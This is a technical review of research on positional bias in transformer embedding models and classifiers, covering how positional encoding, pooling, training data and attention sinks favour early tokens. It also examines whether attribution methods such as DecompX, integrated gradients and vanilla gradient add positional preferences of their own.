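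In *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in three decoders. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 film reviews so that the key phrase came first or last, then measured the effective rank of the hidden embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. Both sets of rewrites had a lower effective rank than the originals, so their embeddings were more alike.

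This is weak evidence for a pull towards the first token, since moving the key phrase to the end had the same effect. The rewrites were also less predictable to the models than the originals, and Yusupov and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may reflect the rewriting itself. In the example they print, both rewrites are shorter than the original, and having fewer tokens can also lower the effective rank.

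Hidden embeddings in encoders also become more similar in deeper layers, as Goyal and colleagues found in BERT. But without a causal mask, there is no particular reason for them to converge on the first word.

### Positional encoding

An encoder with no positional encoding can't favour early text, because it has no information about order. Yu, Han and Park (2026) confirmed this with BERT in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They trained one version to find documents for questions whose answers were always in the first third of the document, and another for questions whose answers were always in the last third. Each version came to favour the part where its answers had been. When they set BERT's positional vectors to zero throughout training, the preference almost disappeared, although the model could still retrieve documents.

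Whether the type of positional encoding matters is less clear. One possible cause is the learned position vectors that BERT-style models add to every token before the first layer. Later layers could use these vectors to identify the opening of the text.

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, measured how much of this label survives. They trained six-layer encoders that differed in their positional encoding, then fitted a linear probe to predict each token's position from its hidden embedding. The table gives the share of the variation in position that the probe explained ($R^2$), where 1 is perfect:

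| Positional encoding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned bias on attention, by distance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The collapse in the last layer seems to come from pretraining, in which the encoder must guess hidden words. Lequeu and colleagues also tried a version that stored position separately, and found that position became much harder to read in the last layer when the word-guessing step used this stored information.

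The early preference doesn't depend on a readable position label. Lee and colleagues found it with all three encodings they compared, and the gap was largest in the rotary models, which should show little of it if such a label were the cause.

A rotary model has other ways to locate the opening. [CLS] always comes first, so a word's distance from [CLS] is its position in the text, and rotary encoding makes that distance available whenever [CLS] attends to the word. A linear probe could also recover a token's position within its own sentence from the rotary encoder's middle layers, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7. The encoders tested were small, read at most 512 tokens, and had not been fine-tuned, and a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly.

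The comparison by Lee and colleagues doesn't establish that rotary encoding causes more bias than learned vectors, because the models differ in much more than their positional encoding, including their training. Wu and Albreiki's comparison doesn't establish it either, because the rotary model, TULIP, was also larger than Long-CLIP.

### Attention from the pooling token

Many encoders take their output from a single token at the start, so text that this token attends to weakly may have little influence on the result. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) studied this in mGTE, an embedding model whose start token serves as [CLS]. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and embedded it with the articles in every possible order.

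The document's embedding was most similar to whichever article came first. With three German articles, the average similarities were 0.94 for the first position and 0.43 for each of the others. With three English articles, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64. Rotating the articles rules out differences in their content as the explanation. It does not rule out the advantage that an opening has when segments are embedded on their own.

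Schuhmacher and colleagues then divided the text into baskets of 128 tokens and added up the start token's attention to each basket, averaged over the last six layers. The first basket of text received the most attention. Attention sometimes rose slightly again in later baskets, which is consistent with some documents' later articles also being well represented. But the attention and similarity profiles only partly matched, and the researchers conclude that attention does not capture the whole pattern. This is unsurprising, because a token's influence also depends on the value vector that its attention weight multiplies.

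Changing the attention is a better test than observing it. The same study rescaled the start token's attention so that each of the $B$ baskets received an equal total, while the proportions within a basket stayed the same:

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{1}{B}\cdot\frac{\alpha_t}{\sum_{u \in b(t)} \alpha_u}$$

Here $b(t)$ is the basket that contains token $t$. The method requires a second pass through the model but no retraining. Applying it to the last six layers lowered the first article's similarity to the document and raised that of later articles. So uneven attention is at least part of the reason the embedding favors early text.

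However, equal attention did not guarantee equal influence. When a German article came first and English ones followed, the correction left the English articles better represented than the German one. Schuhmacher and colleagues tested the correction mainly on mGTE and did not measure whether it improved search results.

The pooling token can't be the whole explanation, because models without one show the bias too. Jina-v3 averages all its final hidden embeddings, yet its similarities for three English articles were 0.79, 0.51 and 0.46. With this model, Schuhmacher and colleagues also averaged each article's hidden embeddings within the document and compared the result with the article embedded alone. The first article changed least. This gives some support to claim (b), that early hidden embeddings hold more of the useful information, but the first article again had the advantage of keeping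 its original positions.

### What training teaches

Training sets the attention weights, so an encoder can pick up a positional bias from its training data. News stories and web pages tend to open with their main point. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) checked 75,000 documents from MS MARCO and found that the passage relevant to a query started a median of 746 characters in. A search model trained on such data can do well by giving openings more weight.

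Coelho and colleagues also tracked when the preference appears. They used a version of T5, a model that pairs an encoder with a decoder, modified to use rotary encoding and read up to 2,048 tokens. Its training had three stages:

1. **Language-model pretraining.** The model fills in missing spans of text.
2. **Contrastive pretraining.** The model learns to give two random excerpts of the same document similar embeddings, and excerpts of different documents dissimilar ones.
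3. **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to match MS MARCO queries with relevant documents.

After the first stage, the model filled in missing spans about equally well throughout a document. The researchers then ran a substring test on 24,000 documents, cutting each into ten equal pieces and comparing each piece's embedding with that of the whole document. After the first stage, the similarities were roughly equal across the pieces. After the second, they fell from the beginning of the document onwards, whether the model pooled through its decoder or by averaging.

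For the third stage, they moved the relevant passage for each of 1,130 queries to ten different places in its document. Search results improved when the passage moved to the very start and got worse when it moved anywhere else. Further fine-tuning on MS MARCO widened the gap.

The flat result after the first stage is a useful control, since the later tests used the same kind of documents. But a model that hasn't been trained to produce embeddings may represent all the pieces similarly because it can't yet distinguish them well. Moving the passages gives stronger evidence, because it shows that the bias toward early text affects the model's results.

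It is puzzling that the bias appears in the second stage, because the excerpts came from random places and nothing marked the opening as important. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to how web documents are written, with the most representative text first. Alternatively, the model may have been trained too little on late positions. Each excerpt covered at most half of the input, so the later part of the window may have been empty throughout this stage.

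Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about truncation. Developers usually cut off the end of an overlong text, and short texts never reach the later positions, so nearly every training example has text at position 10 and far fewer have text at position 500. Lee and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. It fits learned positional vectors best, since each position has its own vector to train. Rotary encoding has no such vectors, although a rotary model would still get less training in attending over long distances.

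### Changing where the answers are

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of training data by changing where the answers lay. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia articles, each answerable from only the first, middle or last third of the article. They then fine-tuned eight pretrained models, four encoders and four decoders, on training sets of about 41,000 questions each. Some sets drew all their answers from a single third. The sets had the same mix of document lengths, so length can't explain differences between them.

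All eight models came to favour the part of the document where their training answers had been. For ModernBERT-large, the NDCG@10 scores on long web passages were:

| Training answers | Test answer at the beginning | Test answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 77.8 | 44.7 |
| Last third | 47.5 | 74.3 |

The two versions have the same architecture and pretraining, so those can't explain why they give more weight to opposite ends of the text. Yu and colleagues attribute the bias to shortcut learning. Contrastive training rewards any feature that separates right documents from wrong ones, and position becomes such a feature if the answers are always in the same place. Training on an even mix of positions weakened the bias considerably, so it is also a possible remedy.

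The models had some tendencies before this training, but they were easy to override. In the original ModernBERT-base, the similarity between each of a document's ten segments and the whole document varied by 0.032, with slightly higher values at the start. After training on early answers, it varied by 0.259. The decoder Qwen3-0.6B began with a clear preference for the end, probably in part because it pools from the last token. Removing the final third of a document changed its embedding by 0.102, compared with 0.014 for the first third. After training on early answers, removing the final third changed the embedding by 0.029, compared with 0.257 for the first third.

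Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base with four kinds of pooling, and under each one the model's positional preference followed the training data. When they rearranged the segments of documents, the preference followed a segment's position more than the kind of content usually found in that position.

An early preference can also persist because it raises scores on common benchmarks. In FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, most of the evidence lies near the beginning of documents. Averaged over the eight models, training on early answers gave a FEVER score of 49.1, compared with 35.7 for training on evenly spread answers, so a developer who chose by FEVER score would pick the more biased model. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, training on early answers gave the lower score, 35.1 compared with 39.3.

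Training data is therefore the best-supported explanation for the direction of the bias, at least in search models. But training on shuffled captions removed only about a third of the drop that Wu and Albreiki measured in Long-CLIP. Some of the rest may come from the causal mask in its text encoder, or from earlier training on captions in their normal order.

There is less evidence for classifiers. A classifier could learn the same shortcut if the words that decide the label usually come early in its training texts, but Yu and colleagues tested only search models. The nearest comparison is Khan and T's work on Laya, which handled boilerplate before the decisive text far better when its training included long documents as well as short ones. In a short training text, the decisive words are always near the start, so a classifier trained on short texts could miss evidence further into a long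 document, even if those words were spread evenly through its training texts.

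## Does a score at a position belong to the word that stands there?

Attribution scores should reveal whether a classifier has learned to give openings more weight, but only if the score at each position reflects the importance of the word there. This is true of methods that score input embeddings, because before the first layer each vector describes only its own token. Methods that score hidden embeddings may not meet this condition, because attention has already mixed in information from other tokens. A high score at the third position then means only that the model relied on information stored there.

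The difference affects how to read the reranker experiment by Jiang and colleagues, whose noise method scores hidden embeddings. The high scores near the start of the passage show where the model kept the information it used, but in the upper layers some of that information may have come from later words.

### How much of a word remains at its position

The measurements of mixing in *On Identifiability in Transformers* come from a method that Brunner, Liu and colleagues call Hidden Token Attribution. It asks how strongly a small change to one token's input embedding $e_i$ would move the hidden embedding $h_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, and divides by the total for all tokens:

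$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial e_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial e_k \rVert}$$

The results are shares that add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues computed them for pretrained BERT on 408 pairs of sentences, with an average of 58 tokens per pair:

| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
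| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

So after a single layer, more than two thirds of the typical hidden embedding comes from context. But even after twelve layers, a token contributes about six times as much at its own position as it would in an even mix of 58 tokens, where each token's share would be 1.7%.

The mixing is also mostly local, with the nearest neighbours contributing the most at every depth, so it is less of a problem for claims about long spans than for claims about single words. If relevance at position 5 belongs to words at positions 3 to 8, a heat map will highlight the wrong word, but a claim that the first hundred tokens dominate a long document would still hold. However, the longest of these inputs had only 92 tokens, so we don't know how far information travels in a long document. In the last layer, nouns, verbs and adjectives kept more of their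 own input than prepositions and determiners did, so a high hidden-layer score on "the" is especially likely to reflect other words.

Hidden Token Attribution is itself an attribution method, so it needs checking. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared its scores with the attention weights inside single attention heads, where the weights show directly how the head mixes its inputs. The correlation between the scores and the weights was above 0.85 in 90% of BERT's heads.

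Pascual and colleagues then compared the positions each head attends to with the input words its output depends on. Heads attended mostly to earlier positions in the early layers and mostly to later positions in the later layers. After layer 4, however, the input words they depended on were spread much more evenly on both sides. By then, the later positions already contained much of the earlier text. Someone who looked only at the attention maps of BERT's upper layers would therefore wrongly conclude that those layers favour the words that come next.

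These measurements used BERT without fine-tuning. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), Conti, Astruc and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. They replaced one token at a time with the most similar token in BERT's vocabulary and measured how far the hidden embeddings moved. In each of 500 reviews, they tracked the five replacements that changed the input least. The average shift grew with each layer except the last. They see this as a sign that input information mixes more in deeper layers, although raw distances would also grow if the vectors got longer.

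In a second test, Conti and colleagues looked for the word whose input embedding was closest to each hidden embedding. In a review that ended by saying an actor "should be ashamed of himself", the vector at the position of "ashamed" stayed closest to "ashamed" through layer 9. At layer 10 the closest match was [SEP], the special token that marks the end of a segment, and "ashamed" came second. By layer 12 the five closest matches were [SEP], "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". They conclude that hidden embeddings become hard to interpret as words from about layer 8 onwards, and that explanations should rely on the first layers.

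In the pretrained model, however, Brunner and colleagues could identify 93% of tokens from the last layer after training a linear map from hidden embeddings back to input embeddings. The word's identity may therefore survive in a form that a simple lookup misses. But this doesn't show that the model used the word's identity when it used that position.

### Moving relevance from positions to words

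Suppose a method gives the hidden embeddings of a three-word text relevance scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we know each word's share $c_{i,j}$ in each hidden embedding, we can pass the relevance back to the words:

$$R_i^{\text{word}} = \sum_j c_{i,j}\,R_j^{\text{hidden}}$$

| Hidden embedding | Relevance | Share of word 1 | Share of word 2 | Share of word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
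| Position 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Relevance of the word** | | **0.24** | **0.28** | **0.48** |

The third word, for example, gets $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.48$. The first position dominates the hidden layer even though, in the input, the third word matters most and the first word matters least. A position profile of the hidden layer would show a strong early bias that the words don't have.

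This calculation is an approximation, because a share measures how much of a vector comes from a word, and the model may use only part of the vector. Suppose the hidden embedding at position 1 is $(3, 5)$, where word 1 supplied the 3 and word 3 supplied the 5. If the classifier reads only the first entry, its output depends entirely on word 1. But word 3 makes up five eighths of the vector by size, so the formula would give it most of the relevance. Shares also have no sign, so they can't show that two words have opposite effects. Since they come from gradients, they describe the effects of small changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a word.

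The chain rule avoids the first two problems by keeping the full matrices of derivatives instead of their sizes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}$$

Gradient times input and integrated gradients do this automatically when computed at the input embeddings. They can be wrong in other ways, but they score the word itself rather than whatever the model later stored at its position.

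### Pooling puts the relevance at position 0

In a classifier that reads only [CLS], the final-layer hidden embeddings at all other positions have no effect on the output. With a linear classifier, for instance, $f = w \cdot h_0 + b$, so $\partial f / \partial h_t = 0$ for every position $t$ other than 0. All the final-layer relevance is therefore at position 0, regardless of the text. Averaging relevance over layers leaves some of this spike in the profile, and readers could easily mistake it for a preference for early text. A decoder that pools from its last token has the same spike at the last position. Average pooling has no spike, since every position gets the gradient $w/n$, but the hidden embeddings it averages still mix information from several positions.

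One layer further down, the relevance spreads to the positions that [CLS] attended to in the last layer. The depth at which most of it has moved away from [CLS] depends on when [CLS] gathers its information. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied this in the 12-layer rerankers MiniLM and MonoBERT-base and the 24-layer MonoBERT-large. All three base their output on the final [CLS] embedding.

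Vast and colleagues stopped [CLS] from receiving information from the other tokens in every layer from the first up to a chosen one, then measured how well the models still ranked documents. Performance held up until the block reached the last few layers, so the models can rank documents well without the information [CLS] takes in before then.

They also applied each model's trained classification head to the [CLS] embedding after every layer, to find where the head could first tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. This happened after about layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but around layer 3 in MonoBERT-base. The early result for MonoBERT-base may still be consistent with the blocking experiment, since [CLS] could start collecting information early and yet recover everything it needs from the last layers when the early ones are blocked. These results are also approximate,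 because the head wasn't trained on embeddings from intermediate layers.

The route information takes is just as important for interpreting scores. In the early and middle layers, the query and the document exchange information in both directions. In later layers, signals from the document collect at the query's positions. They reach [CLS] only in the last few layers, mostly from the query in MiniLM and from both query and document in the two MonoBERT models.

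Because the query comes first in the input, relevance in these models moves toward the front over successive layers, even when the words that decided the ranking were in the document. Someone who scored MiniLM's hidden embeddings just before [CLS] attends to them would find high scores near the start and could wrongly infer that the model had hardly used the document. A sentiment classifier has no query where signals can collect, so this cause of high early scores may be specific to search.

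Brunner and colleagues traced the [CLS] embedding in pretrained BERT back to the input and found that the largest contributions came from around position 30, from the tokens on either side of the [SEP] that separates the two sentences. They attribute this to BERT's pretraining, in which the model used [CLS] to predict whether the second sentence followed the first. So [CLS] can hold all the final relevance at position 0 and still draw mainly on the middle of the text rather than the opening words.

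### Carrying each word through the network

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid the problem with shares by never reducing a word's contribution to a single number until the end. They write each hidden embedding as a sum of vectors, one for each input token $k$:

$$h_j = \sum_k h_{j \leftarrow k}$$

At the input, each embedding consists only of its own token's part. DecompX then sends all the parts through every step of the network:

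1. **Attention.** Each part goes through the same matrices as the full embedding and gets the model's actual attention weights. The residual connection then adds back the parts that were already there.
2. **Normalization.** BERT rescales each embedding by its standard deviation. DecompX divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole embedding, so the parts still add up.
3. **Feed-forward network.** The nonlinear function $g$ is the difficult step, because $g(a+b)$ usually differs from $g(a)+g(b)$. DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin whose slope is $g(z)/z$, where $z$ is the neuron's actual total input.
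4. **Biases.** These constant vectors belong to no token. DecompX divides each one among the tokens, giving more to parts that are long and closely aligned with it.
5. **Classification head.** The parts of the final [CLS] embedding pass through the head in the same way, which gives each token a score $y_{c \leftarrow k}$ for each class $c$. The scores add up to the model's output for that class, before its conversion into a probability.

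The third step preserves the total exactly, but how it divides that total among the words is only a convention. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, which is close to what BERT's neurons do. If one word contributes 3 and another −1, the neuron outputs 2 and DecompX gives the words scores of 3 and −1. If they contribute 1 and −3, the neuron outputs 0 and both words get 0, although deleting the second word would make the neuron output 1.

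Modarressi and colleagues ran the usual faithfulness test, masking the highest-scoring tokens in sentences from film reviews. The results below are averages over different amounts of masking, and ALTI is an earlier method that uses rollout to combine its layers:

| Method | Accuracy after masking | Drop in probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 40.8% | 0.627 |
| ALTI | 57.7% | 0.416 |
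| Integrated gradients | 64.5% | 0.340 |
| Gradient times input | 66.7% | 0.310 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the gradient methods, because Modarressi and colleagues scored each token by the length of its vector. Lengths have no sign, so these methods could mask words that counted against the prediction, which DecompX would leave in place. The comparison with rollout is more informative. Even without biases, feed-forward networks or the classification head, DecompX beat a rollout method on this test. So reducing the parts to single numbers between layers does lose information, as the $(3, 5)$ example suggests.

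Leaving out the classification head hurt DecompX's scores more than leaving out either the biases or the feed-forward networks. Without the head, DecompX can measure how much of the [CLS] vector came from each token but not how the classifier uses it, so the score has to be the length of the token's contribution again. That length would stay the same if the sentiment head were replaced with a completely different one, and it can't show which class a token supports. In one pair of sentences where the model predicted that the first implied the second, older methods highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX showed that these words mattered for a different label, "contradiction".

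DecompX has two limits that matter for early tokens. It treats the attention weights as fixed, so a word gets no credit for drawing attention toward or away from other words. The masking test also never masks special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP], so a good result doesn't show whether their scores are right. Modarressi and colleagues found that [SEP] got a disproportionately high score when they left out the biases, although the order of importance in their example stayed the same. Attention sinks also usually form at special tokens.

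### Why models rest their attention on the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. In many heads in large language models, the unneeded weight goes to the first token, often a special token that marks the beginning of the string. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is useful because it limits mixing. If every head in a deep model mixed in information from across the text, the hidden embeddings would become too similar to tell apart.

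The first token's value vector can be very small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to a first token whose value is 0.1, and weight 0.2 to a word whose value is 3. The first token contributes 0.08 and the word contributes 0.6. If we used raw attention weights as attribution scores, we would credit the first token with 80% of the output, although it supplied only about 12%.

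Barbero and colleagues found a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-string token, which had the smallest value vector in their example. They also changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the hidden embeddings when they removed the beginning-of-string token.

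Sinks are more common in bigger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 78% in the 405B version. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models, in which sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones.

The small models also show whether the sink belongs to a particular token or to the first position. Some always had a beginning-of-string token at the start of their training inputs, and others had no such fixed token. The table counts a head as having a sink if it gave the first position at least 0.3 of its attention on average. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better:

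| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed first token | With that token | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Fixed first token | Without it | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No fixed first token | With a marker in front | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| No fixed first token | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |

The model came to depend on a fixed token so heavily that removing it ruined the predictions. When there was no fixed token, whichever token came first served as the attention sink. This second case is more likely to mislead readers of attribution scores, because an ordinary word at the start of a text could attract attention, and perhaps relevance, that has nothing to do with its meaning.

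### Relevance on the beginning-of-string token

Attention on a sink doesn't automatically become attribution, since a good method takes the small value vector into account. The amount of attribution sinks can get is therefore a little surprising. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens in *ADAG*, a system for automatically describing a model's internal computations. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer and used web texts that activated them strongly. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-string token.

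Arora and colleagues suspect a link to attention sinks but did not test it, and they left the token out of the rest of their analysis. Their result is about the activation of single neurons, so it doesn't show that most of the model's final output comes from this token.

This may be partly because the first token in a decoder can attend only to itself, so a beginning-of-string token has exactly the same hidden embeddings in every text. Its contribution to later positions acts like a constant, scaled by the attention it receives. Arora and colleagues' method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that conserves relevance, so the part of a neuron's activation that is the same in every text must still be assigned to some token. The beginning-of-string token is a natural candidate. Many small contributions could also add up over dozens of layers.

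On this account, the score could correctly measure the first token's contribution and still be useless for explaining why one review came out positive and another negative, because both reviews began with the same token.

### Sinks in encoders

Encoders have sinks too, but not only at the start. *What are you sinking?* (2025) found that in BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, early layers favour the opening special token, while middle and late layers favour the closing one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that BERT's deeper layers send a large part of their attention to [SEP] and [CLS] regardless of meaning. If sink attention affected an encoder's attribution scores, it would probably inflate them at both ends, mostly on special tokens. Sinks are therefore a poor explanation for high scores on the first few ordinary words.

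Brunner and colleagues found evidence that much of this attention has no effect. Each attention head in BERT outputs a vector with 64 entries. When a text has more than 64 tokens, the vectors that the head combines cannot all be linearly independent, so one can move attention weight between tokens without changing the output. Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that makes no difference and called the remainder effective attention. In effective attention, BERT's large peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared.

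However, the method usually has nothing to subtract in a text of 64 tokens or fewer, so the peak on [SEP] would remain even if [SEP] contributed just as little.

In the rerankers, a gradient-based method seems to have overrated a sink. Vast and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients to score the attention between parts of the input. In both MonoBERT models, the method rated some transfers of information to the [SEP] tokens as important. But when they scored the feed-forward neurons, the processing at the [SEP] positions was unimportant, so the models apparently made little use of the information that arrived there. Vast and colleagues conclude that [SEP] mainly served to draw attention away from other tokens.

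None of these encoder studies measured the share of input attribution that goes to special tokens, so none is a direct counterpart to the Llama result.

### Artefact or real dependence?

A high score on a sink is an artefact if the method counts attention that contributes nothing to the output. This is the main danger with raw attention and rollout, which ignore value vectors. The score is harder to call an artefact when removing the token changes the output, as it did dramatically in Barbero and colleagues' small models. A deletion test would rank their fixed first token as the most important in the input, and in a sense that ranking would be right, but the test can't show that the token carried any information about the text.

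Some sinks carry information. In an encoder, [CLS] and [SEP] can attend to every token, so unlike a decoder's first token, they can store information about the text and pass it on. When Vast and colleagues blocked the query and the document from sending information directly to [CLS], MonoBERT-large fell below the level of random ranking, but MonoBERT-base and MiniLM stayed above it. Some of the signal must have reached the final [CLS] embedding another way, and the [SEP] tokens are the obvious candidates. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) similarly distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that serve as shared communication channels, and notes that the two can look alike on an attention map. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) adds that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures, so a finding about one model may not carry over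 to another.

A sink can influence the output through the amount of attention it gets. Vast and colleagues blocked [CLS] in MiniLM from receiving anything except its own embedding, in every layer, and the model kept about 80% of its ranking performance. They call this an information leak. It probably arises because their block sets the unwanted attention weights to zero but leaves [CLS]'s attention weight on itself unchanged. The model had computed that weight relative to the weights on all the other tokens, so its size still depended on the query and the document.

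They then tested one query with an unrelated document. As they raised [CLS]'s attention weight on itself from 0 to 1, the predicted relevance also rose, with a correlation of 0.92. They suggest that MiniLM searches for signs of irrelevance and, if it finds none, leaves its attention on [CLS] and predicts that the document is relevant. This is an early result from a single example, but if it holds up, a high score on [CLS] would reflect a real dependence on the absence of anything in the text that counts against the document. Methods that treat attention weights as constants, including DecompX, would give the words no credit for this dependence.

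## Do attribution methods add positional preferences of their own?

Method bias is hard to isolate in ordinary classifiers, because the important words may cluster in one part of the text and the model may also have a positional bias. In a December 2025 study, Kamp, Bakker and Blok tried to remove both complications by training models on labels unrelated to the text.

### Models with nothing to learn

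Kamp, Bakker and Blok built three artificial datasets of 20-token sequences. One mixes nouns, determiners and full stops, another contains only full stops and commas, and the third consists of distinct punctuation marks. The labels were random, so neither the tokens nor their positions predicted them. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on each dataset with ten random seeds. The models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

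To explain the predictions, they used the six default methods of a Python library that Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) present in *ferret*. The library's versions differ in some details from the textbook ones:

- **Partition SHAP** doesn't treat all tokens alike. As the SHAP documentation explains, it divides credit among groups of tokens, then among smaller groups within them.
- **LIME** replaces tokens with [MASK] instead of deleting them, so the other tokens keep their positions. ferret also scores each occurrence of a word separately.
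- **Vanilla gradient** adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because Captum, which does the underlying calculation, returns absolute values by default. The score is never negative.
- **Gradient times input** is the textbook version.
- **Integrated gradients** comes in two versions, with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. In ferret the baseline is a row of [PAD] tokens between [CLS] and [SEP].

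Attanasio and colleagues ran all six on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment classifier rated 92% likely to be positive. The table shows the token with the highest score for "positive":

| Method | Highest-scoring token | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | "Great" and "great" (tied) | 1 and 5 | 0.35 |
| LIME | "nap" | 6 | 0.17 |
| Vanilla gradient | "nap" | 6 | 0.23 |
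| Gradient times input | "nap" | 6 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | "movie" | 2 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied | "Great" | 1 | −0.09 |

To tell whether any of these methods has a positional preference, one has to check which position gets the top score across many inputs, not just in one sentence.

### Measuring distance from an even spread

Kamp, Bakker and Blok recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each sequence. With 20 positions and no preference, each position should come out on top about 5% of the time. They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

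$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a text has four positions and the top score falls on them with frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An even spread would be 0.25 each, so $M$ is 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.175. The first sum is 0.149 and the second is 0.154. Their average is 0.152, and the distance is its square root, 0.39.

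The study applies this distance in three ways:

- **Bias-cons** compares a method's distributions across the ten seeds. A low value means that the pattern is consistent from one training run to the next.
- **Bias-agg** combines the runs and measures how far the method's distribution is from an even spread.
- **Bias-attr** measures how far the method's distribution is from those of the other methods on the same model and data.

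With 20 positions, a method that always gave its top score to the same position would have a Bias-agg of 0.92. A value of 0.66 could mean that one position gets about 76% of the top scores and the other 19 share the rest evenly.

These metrics count only which token scored highest, not by how much. If the first token scored 0.0011 in every sequence and all others scored 0.0010, Bias-agg would be at its maximum. A low value is also no evidence that a method is faithful. A method that assigned scores at random would do almost perfectly on both Bias-agg and Bias-cons, because its top scores would be spread evenly across positions in every run.

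### Position against vocabulary

Kamp, Bakker and Blok also measured lexical bias, which is the same distance computed over which token gets the top score instead of where it stands. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens had already found in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that different methods systematically select different classes of words. Averaged over the six methods, the Bias-agg values were:

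| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Lexical, BERT | Lexical, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, determiners, full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Distinct punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

On the first and third datasets, BERT's explanations had more positional bias and ModernBERT's had more lexical bias. Kamp, Bakker and Blok call this a trade-off between the two biases.

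Part of the trade-off probably comes from how the biases are measured, because they can't both be at their maximum in shuffled data. Suppose each sequence contains one question mark in a random place. A method that always gives the question mark its top score has the largest possible lexical bias and zero positional bias. If it always chooses the first position instead, the top score lands on random marks, and the results are reversed.

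This may also explain why positional bias was so high with only full stops and commas. A method that always scored commas highest would still have many of them to rank, and a slight bias toward some positions could determine which one ranked first.

### Which end the scores favoured

Vanilla gradient had by far the strongest positional bias on the full-stop-and-comma data. Here it is beside two of the other methods:

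| Method | BERT: distance from even spread | BERT: distance from other methods | ModernBERT: distance from even spread | ModernBERT: distance from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

In ModernBERT, vanilla gradient favoured the first position (index 0), while BERT's explanations leaned towards the end of the sequence. This experiment therefore shows a clear case of an early token dominating the scores, but only for one method on one of the two models.

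The positional bias also depended on the data. With distinct punctuation marks, vanilla gradient in ModernBERT had a positional bias of only 0.05, while its lexical bias rose to 0.56. If the method simply added a bonus to the first token, as in the first section's toy example, the bonus should have appeared there too, unless the differences between punctuation marks were large enough to hide it.

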